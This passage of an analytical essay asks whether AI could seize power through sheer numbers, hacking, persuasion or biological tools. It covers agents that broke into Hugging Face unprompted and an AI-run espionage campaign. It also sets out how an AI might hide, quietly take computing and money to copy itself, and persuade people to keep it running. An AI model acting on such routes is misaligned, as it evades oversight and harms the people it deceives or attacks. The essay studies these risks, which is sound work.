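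The first AI to match human experts may need to reason at great length to do so. In that case, its developer could run only relatively few copies at that level, even if the same computers could run an enormous number of copies of a weaker model.

Falling costs and rising investment would further increase the number of AIs that could run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment in AI hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply the effective supply of computing by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If this continued for ten years, the supply would grow ten-billion-fold, enough to replace each AI running today with more AIs than there are people.

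Even if investment stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster, 13-fold a year since 2023, although competition between sellers accounts for some of this. It also reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

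These trends describe AI of a fixed ability. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced models may need much more computing per copy, and that developers may use their extra computing for research or simulations instead of running more AIs.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that he expects "powerful AI" could run as millions of copies on the computers used to train it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To convey the danger, he imagines 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

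A million copies at ten times human speed do as much work as ten million at human speed, but they also need about as much computing. We therefore can't multiply one of Epoch AI's estimates by ten to account for speed.

Amodei's geniuses also come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because each surpasses the best people in most fields. So even if 50 million of them could take over the world, the same number of AIs with the abilities of an ordinary professional might not.

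### Do AI agents work well together?

Karnofsky's argument requires the AIs to act together. Several million AIs that couldn't agree on a plan, or couldn't carry one out, would be much less dangerous than one would expect from their number.

There is good evidence that large groups of agents can achieve a lot. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem came from a large number of agents working together. But it also cites research in which a single agent often did as well as a team of identical ones, and in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

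Agents can also organise themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no person had assembled them into a team. METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact without permission and about 700 joined the attack.

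Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in which several users' requests to AI agents competed for the same resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The users either shared one agent or each had their own. The researchers tested up to five models and usually ran each scenario 20 times.

A single agent did better than a team in all four settings. When the agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. Without messages, the teams achieved only 7%. Larger teams also had a higher share of idle members. Among GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 82% did something in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen.

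Some teams had the information they needed but failed to use it. In one setting, agents arranged meals and trips for a group, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived.

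Paliskara and colleagues often closed the gap with simple changes. When teams shared a computing budget, adding a leader improved their performance at every size. With four or eight users, teams did better than the single agent if their leader had instructions to rank jobs by value. At the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

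Because these agents served different people, the results are better evidence about AIs with different owners than about copies that share one goal. They are therefore relevant to whether rival companies and governments could use their AIs to keep each other's in check, as many people hope. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if AIs everywhere join forces against humans. If they don't, a hostile population of AIs would face both people and all the other AIs, and its share of the total would matter more than its size.

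Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) tested teams that did share a goal. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings. The researchers compared five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

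With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another task.

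Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. On the news task, the explanation fitted only one model well.

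Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built from other companies' models may behave differently.

In these tasks, a program that did worse on safety generally did better on cost or readership, so the low safety scores don't mean that the teams were less capable. Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues had earlier found that simulated firms of AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. A group of AIs might therefore cause harm that any one of them, working alone, would have prevented, even if none of them is hostile. A hostile group could have the same weakness, since each member might rely on the others to check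 that the plan would work.

### What limits the power of numbers?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each of a hundred researchers independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But if they all think in exactly the same way, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds is still 10%. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

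Experiments have found this kind of uniformity. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents chose between roads after receiving the same warning. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, while people's habits varied enough to spread them out. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did.

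Sometimes it is easy to make agents choose differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between services. When the instructions gave every member of a group the same number, too many made the same choice. Giving the members different numbers reduced the waste, even though the agents chose each service about as often overall. Random numbers help agents spread out across the options they have, but not come up with an idea that none of them would have. For that, developers would have to make the copies think differently, which Trammell expects to become possible.

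AI copies that reason alike can often predict what the others will do, which can help them work as a group. Their similarity also makes the group fragile, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

Hardware is another limit. AI chips need advanced packaging and a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the supply of both in 2025. An AI population can't grow faster than factories produce chips, unless it takes over chips used for other work or uses its own more efficiently.

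Existing chips are expensive to use. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. To match the number of AIs a leading developer runs, a group of AIs would have to find similar sums or secretly use the developer's own machines. Karnofsky suggests how they might do either and keep people from switching them off, but a small group of AIs would have to do this before it had many others to help.

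Finally, extra workers may add little beyond a certain point. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Effort is also wasted when two groups make the same discovery. Trammell argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide and combine their work. AIs should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their results immediately. Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but thinks the difficulty of dividing the work could delay it.

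A shortage of computing for experiments could have a similar effect. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which research needs both workers and computing, and neither can fully replace the other. If both carry equal weight, the rate of progress is

(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is the amount of computing, L is the amount of labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that C and L both start at 1 and that ρ is −0.2. As the number of researchers grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the rate of progress approaches 2⁵, or 32 times its original level. Forethought rounds this to 30. The limit depends heavily on the value of ρ, which nobody has measured for research by AIs. Even a thirtyfold increase would pack thirty years of progress in AI software into one.

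Work that consists of many separate attempts is much less limited in this way. A thousand copies can search a thousand computer networks for weaknesses at the same time, without having to combine their results, and an attacker may need only one of them to succeed.

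## Is skill at hacking enough?

Hacking means getting into computer systems without their owners' permission. It is on both Bostrom's list of superpowers and Sotala's list of crucial capabilities, and is the strongest candidate for a single skill that could bring wide power. Banks, hospitals, armies and power companies all depend on software, and one hacker can try to break into many of them remotely. An attack that works on one copy of a program usually works on every other copy until someone fixes the flaw. A successful break-in may give the hacker money, secrets, control of machinery, or computers on which an AI could run more copies of itself.

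### Damage without intelligence

In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya scrambled the data on the computers it reached and left no working way to restore it. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers, and the drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

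NotPetya did all this by following fixed instructions. Skilled people had to write those instructions, but the attack required no intelligence once it began. An AI that could write such a program wouldn't have to outthink anyone while the program spread.

However, nobody gained control of Maersk. NotPetya's makers could not control it after releasing it, and it also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days. The attack's total damage was roughly 0.01% of world economic output that year, and the attack fell far short of Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, which is ten million deaths.

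Destroying a company's data takes one successful attack. Running the company through its computers is much harder, because the attacker must keep the staff from noticing or intervening for as long as it wants to stay in control. An AI could therefore be extremely destructive without being able to control any organization.

### How well can AI hack?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. A model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one of them fails. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over an entire network called The Last Ones, a task AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared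 with 16 for the next-best model. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The Last Ones was a fairly easy target. It was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

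Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies because it was worried about the model's hacking skill, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Sceptics suspected that this skill was exaggerated, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public tests of hacking skill into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

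Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at this than earlier models. Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better at finding them. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

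AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weak route for models to find, but this one had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

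In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve runs are enough to show that the success wasn't luck, since a model that solved the network only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing so twelve times in a row. The cost matters as much as the success rate, because a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at the median price.

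AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its networks before. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

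The test still left out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use.
- Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no security team that could notice an intruder and respond.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.
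- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

AISI wanted to measure capability, so the missing safeguards don't weaken the result. The missing security team matters more, because the models had no opponents who could react. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test required.

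Real software is still difficult for these models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in a few months, but the model failed more than 60% of the challenges.

### AI in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its model Claude did most of the hacking. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, calls it the first large-scale case of its kind.

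Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes made things up, reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret it had discovered.

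The people using Claude did little of the work, but they chose the targets and would decide what to do with anything it stole. They also already had the means to profit from a break-in. A state, for example, has factories that can use a company's stolen designs and diplomats who can use a ministry's stolen plans.

AI has since played a larger part in attacks. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous systems against several government organisations in one Asian country in August 2026. It also regards the July break-in at Hugging Face as a complete attack on a real company's network by AI acting on its own.

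In September, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining easily available hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run.

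According to the NCSC, these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their AI agents used no tools that a typical attacker would lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Similarly, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Martin reports that in most cases they used basic methods, such as trying passwords that someone had left exposed.

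These cases are less impressive than Zero Energy, but they are better evidence on whether an AI needs superintelligence to get into real systems. Many organisations defend themselves so poorly that an attacker with ordinary skill can break into some of them by trying a great many. The NCSC's announcement *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts that more serious targets will follow, with AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

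### Getting in, staying in and gaining control

Booz Allen divides a cyberattack into seven stages, which begin with gathering information about the target and typically end with control of its network. An attacker who completes all seven stages controls the organisation's computers, but its employees, customers and bank can still decide for themselves what to do.

AISI's tests mainly show that models can spread through a network from a starting point inside it. The Last Ones gives the attacker access to the network from the start, and the setup error in Zero Energy gave the models a similar advantage. The real attacks show that AI can often get in from outside, though Claude failed against most of its thirty targets.

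There is much less evidence that an AI could stay in a network once people were looking for it. Thesis9 points out that Zero Energy could not show whether a model can avoid detection or keep its access, because no security team was watching. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign, investigated for about ten days and closed the attackers' accounts.

Hackers who use a company's model have this weakness because the company can monitor what the model does. An AI would have the same weakness if it ran on its developer's computers, but not if it ran on machines that nobody was checking. Human attackers can already run open models on such machines. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. It could not say whether open models would match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

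Staying hidden doesn't require superhuman ability, because people have done it for years. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. An AI as skilled as that group might do the same, but no public test has shown an AI doing so against active defenders.

No AI is known to have turned a break-in into lasting influence, and human hackers have found this hard. In 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used them to order transfers of almost $1 billion from its account in New York. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York blocked most of the orders, and the hackers got away with $81 million. To get even that much, they needed people in the Philippines to collect the money and pass it through casinos.

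Stolen data has a similar limitation. An AI can sell it or use it for blackmail, but this works only if somebody pays or gives in to the threat. Control of machinery has more direct effects, but the people who normally run the machinery can often regain control.

The history of spying also suggests that hacking alone rarely brings control. The United States, China and Russia have employed large numbers of excellent hackers for decades. They have stolen secrets and damaged equipment, but none has taken control of another major country by breaking into its computers. This is only moderate evidence about AI, because governments hold back partly for fear of retaliation, and they can't hire a thousand more experts overnight. A group of AIs might have no territory to retaliate against, and it could add members as fast as it found computers to run them on.

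Many simultaneous attacks could be much more destructive than a single one. Maersk could recover from NotPetya because its computer suppliers, its banks and most telephone networks were still working. If thousands of attacks disabled all of these at once, each victim would have to recover without the others' help, and long failures of power, water or medical supplies could kill many people. This is the most plausible way for hacking to give an AI a major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense. Nobody knows how many systems would have to fail, or for how long, to kill millions of people.

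The same attack would be a poor way to take over the world, because the AIs would need the electricity, chip factories and repair crews they had disabled. An AI that wanted lasting power would do better to cause no visible damage. It might draw a little computing power from many data centres, take money in amounts too small to cause alarm, and use both to run more copies of itself. That could give it a foothold, but only if it could stay hidden for months or years, an ability the tests have not measured.

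### Do these models count as narrow?

The models that are best at hacking can also do many other things, unlike AlphaGo, which can only play Go. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking skill came from training in programming, reasoning and working on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many kinds of test.

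The evidence from Mythos and Astra is therefore about broad models that are also very good at hacking, so it can't show that a program that can only hack would be dangerous. NotPetya does show that such a program can at least be destructive. If hacking skill comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, a narrow system may never be the best hacker. Developers would also find it hard to build an AI that programs very well but is useless to attackers.

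Unlike AlphaGo, which can only play Go, these models have a range of skills that makes them more dangerous after a break-in. A model that has taken over a company's network can also read its contracts, work out who approves payments and write to those people in their own language.

None of this makes the models superintelligent, and GPT-6.2 Astra didn't even meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says Mythos probably isn't even AGI, and calls the question a distraction because an AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm.

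GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't have Bostrom's hacking superpower either, because network defenders can use copies of it too. OpenAI offers approved security workers a version with fewer restrictions. An AI without that superpower could still get into many networks, but it would need people to keep approving its payments and leave its machines switched on to keep what it gained there.

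## Is skill at persuasion or biology enough?

People approve payments, guard power stations, repair machines and run laboratories. An AI that could persuade enough of them to do what it wanted would have the use of their labor, access and authority, and wouldn't need robots or stolen passwords. Hacking alone would not give it this cooperation. The AI could also persuade people to leave it switched on.

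Sotala's list of crucial capabilities includes both social manipulation and biological warfare, but these would give an AI different kinds of power. An AI can use persuasion to influence people who go on living and working, whereas a biological weapon can kill people but can't replace the work they did, such as running power stations or signing contracts.

### How persuasive are AI models?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions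 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used in training. Post-training, which developers do after a model's main training, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to moral values did worse than both.

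Developers may therefore be able to make a fairly weak model persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as an early version of GPT-4o achieved. Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as huge ones (University of Oxford, 2025), but the whole system in this test was not small, because it used GPT-4o to choose the replies.

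Greater persuasiveness tended to come with less accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate, but when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people, because a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

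### Does personal information help?

Many people fear that AI will use personal data to tailor its arguments to each listener. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). Each participant spent ten minutes debating either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether scientists should experiment on animals. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

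The final version of the study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 participants. In pairs where one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal information beat the human opponent 64.4% of the time. Its odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81% higher than a human's (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). In the earlier version, with 820 participants, GPT-4 without personal information had odds only 21% higher than a human's, a difference that could have been due to chance.

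Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that personal information added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. Tailoring probably helps, but much less than Salvi and colleagues' results suggest. An AI would not need detailed information about everyone to be persuasive.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

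| Human persuaders | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. Among participants who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups that talked to humans.

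Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

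The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were not superintelligent, yet they beat world champion debaters at persuasion, partly because written conversation suits them. In Bostrom's terms, their advantage looks more like speed than quality. A politician or a friend might be more persuasive than a debater, but the experiments did not test either.

The effects mostly faded. In the earlier experiments with 77,000 people, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants from the later experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

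### From opinions to actions

To gain power through persuasion, an AI would have to get people to do things for it, and people do not always act on a changed opinion. Opinions about candidates may also be harder to change than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That shift could matter in a close election if it lasted, but most of those people would still have voted for Trump.

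In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, participants talked to a model for about seven minutes. To sign, they had to visit a separate website and give their name and email address. A persuasive conversation increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral one in the first experiment, and by 19.7 in the second.

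The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The people whose opinions changed were mainly those who had not supported the petition, while AI got signatures mainly from existing supporters. An AI that needed human helpers might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to try to convert opponents.

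AI can also persuade people to give away money. In the 2026 study with debaters, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect from either conversation.

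Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are easy, and the participants were earning money for taking part. An engineer who kept an AI running against orders would risk losing their job, and might have to lie to colleagues for months. No experiment shows that a short conversation can make someone do that. The effects faded, so an AI would probably have to keep talking to its helpers, which it could easily do if they wanted to listen.

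Averages may also understate the danger. If an AI talks to a hundred million people and only one in 100,000 would break the law for it, that is still a thousand people. The AI would have difficulty finding them without alerting everyone else. Some of the people it approached would report it, and a developer that monitored its conversations could switch it off after the first few attempts.

Opponents could also use persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest use it, the companies that supply it may gain the influence, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. An AI that secretly favoured one side could have a similar influence if everyone relied on it.

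Models have already persuaded people better than experts without reaching any limit, although some theories of communication predict a ceiling on how far anyone can be persuaded, and a formal version of persuasion has been proved NP-complete. An AI would find it harder to get the right people to listen and then to act when acting requires them to make some sacrifice.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

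An AI can also influence people who have become attached to it, even if it never wins an argument. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back.

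In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the company said that only 0.1% of daily users still relied on the model, which is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. A campaign called #Keep4o spread on social media, and its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". Fortune (2026) reported that during a live podcast with Altman, one of the hosts said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in.

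The Decoder describes a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% showed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and some users had named the model. Another 13% or so came from people who depended on it for work. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote.

GPT-4o's users campaigned to keep it because of their own feelings for it, and they got it about six more months in ChatGPT. They were rejecting a more capable model, so GPT-4o's influence did not come from superior reasoning. There is also no sign that it planned the campaign. A model that deliberately made people fond of it might gain more influence.

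The campaign's failure in February shows how limited this influence was. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI shut off access to GPT-4o on the planned date. Users could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they could not run the model themselves because they did not have its files. If GPT-4o had been an open model, they could have kept running it after OpenAI shut off access.

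### Narrow tools in biology and chemistry

Scientists use AI to predict how molecules behave and to find promising medicines. Many of these tools, like AlphaFold, are narrow and cannot hold a conversation or make a plan. Such a tool may still be dangerous, because knowledge about what harms the body can be used to prevent harm or to cause it.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and their colleagues describe using a drug-discovery model to list toxic molecules instead of medicines. The model listed 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) says the exercise began as a thought experiment and calls the result a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

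The list was a set of predictions rather than a weapon, and someone would still have had to make a substance, confirm that it worked and use it against people. The model could do none of this and had no goal of its own. The case shows that a program without general intelligence can do one part of dangerous work very quickly if a person chooses to use it that way.

More such tools now exist. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, is the closest thing to an official international assessment. In a summary of its findings, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That figure doesn't measure how many people could misuse them. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses, and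 calls for several layers of defence to be in place before anyone shows that an AI-enabled weapon works.

Governments could restrict the most dangerous narrow tools without restricting all AI. The RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes "if-then" rules for this. Each rule specifies a dangerous capability and what policymakers should do if a tool reaches it.

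### How much do general models help?

General models such as ChatGPT could help in a different way, by explaining things to people who lack training. The best public test of this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a demanding series of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models.

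Only four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the main tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, which suggests a modest benefit. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and current ones are much better.

Developers have become more worried since then. In 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smaller and cheaper ones.

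Anthropic separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 might help with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed for new ones. It called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 conclusion, points out that the conclusion depends on labour-intensive tests.

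Official assessments are also cautious. According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report finds that general models lower some barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, but that practical obstacles leave the real risk very uncertain. In October 2026, the head of MI5, the British security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that AISI found models better at answering biology questions but still weak at carrying out a design task from start to finish. According to MIT Technology Review Japan, many scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

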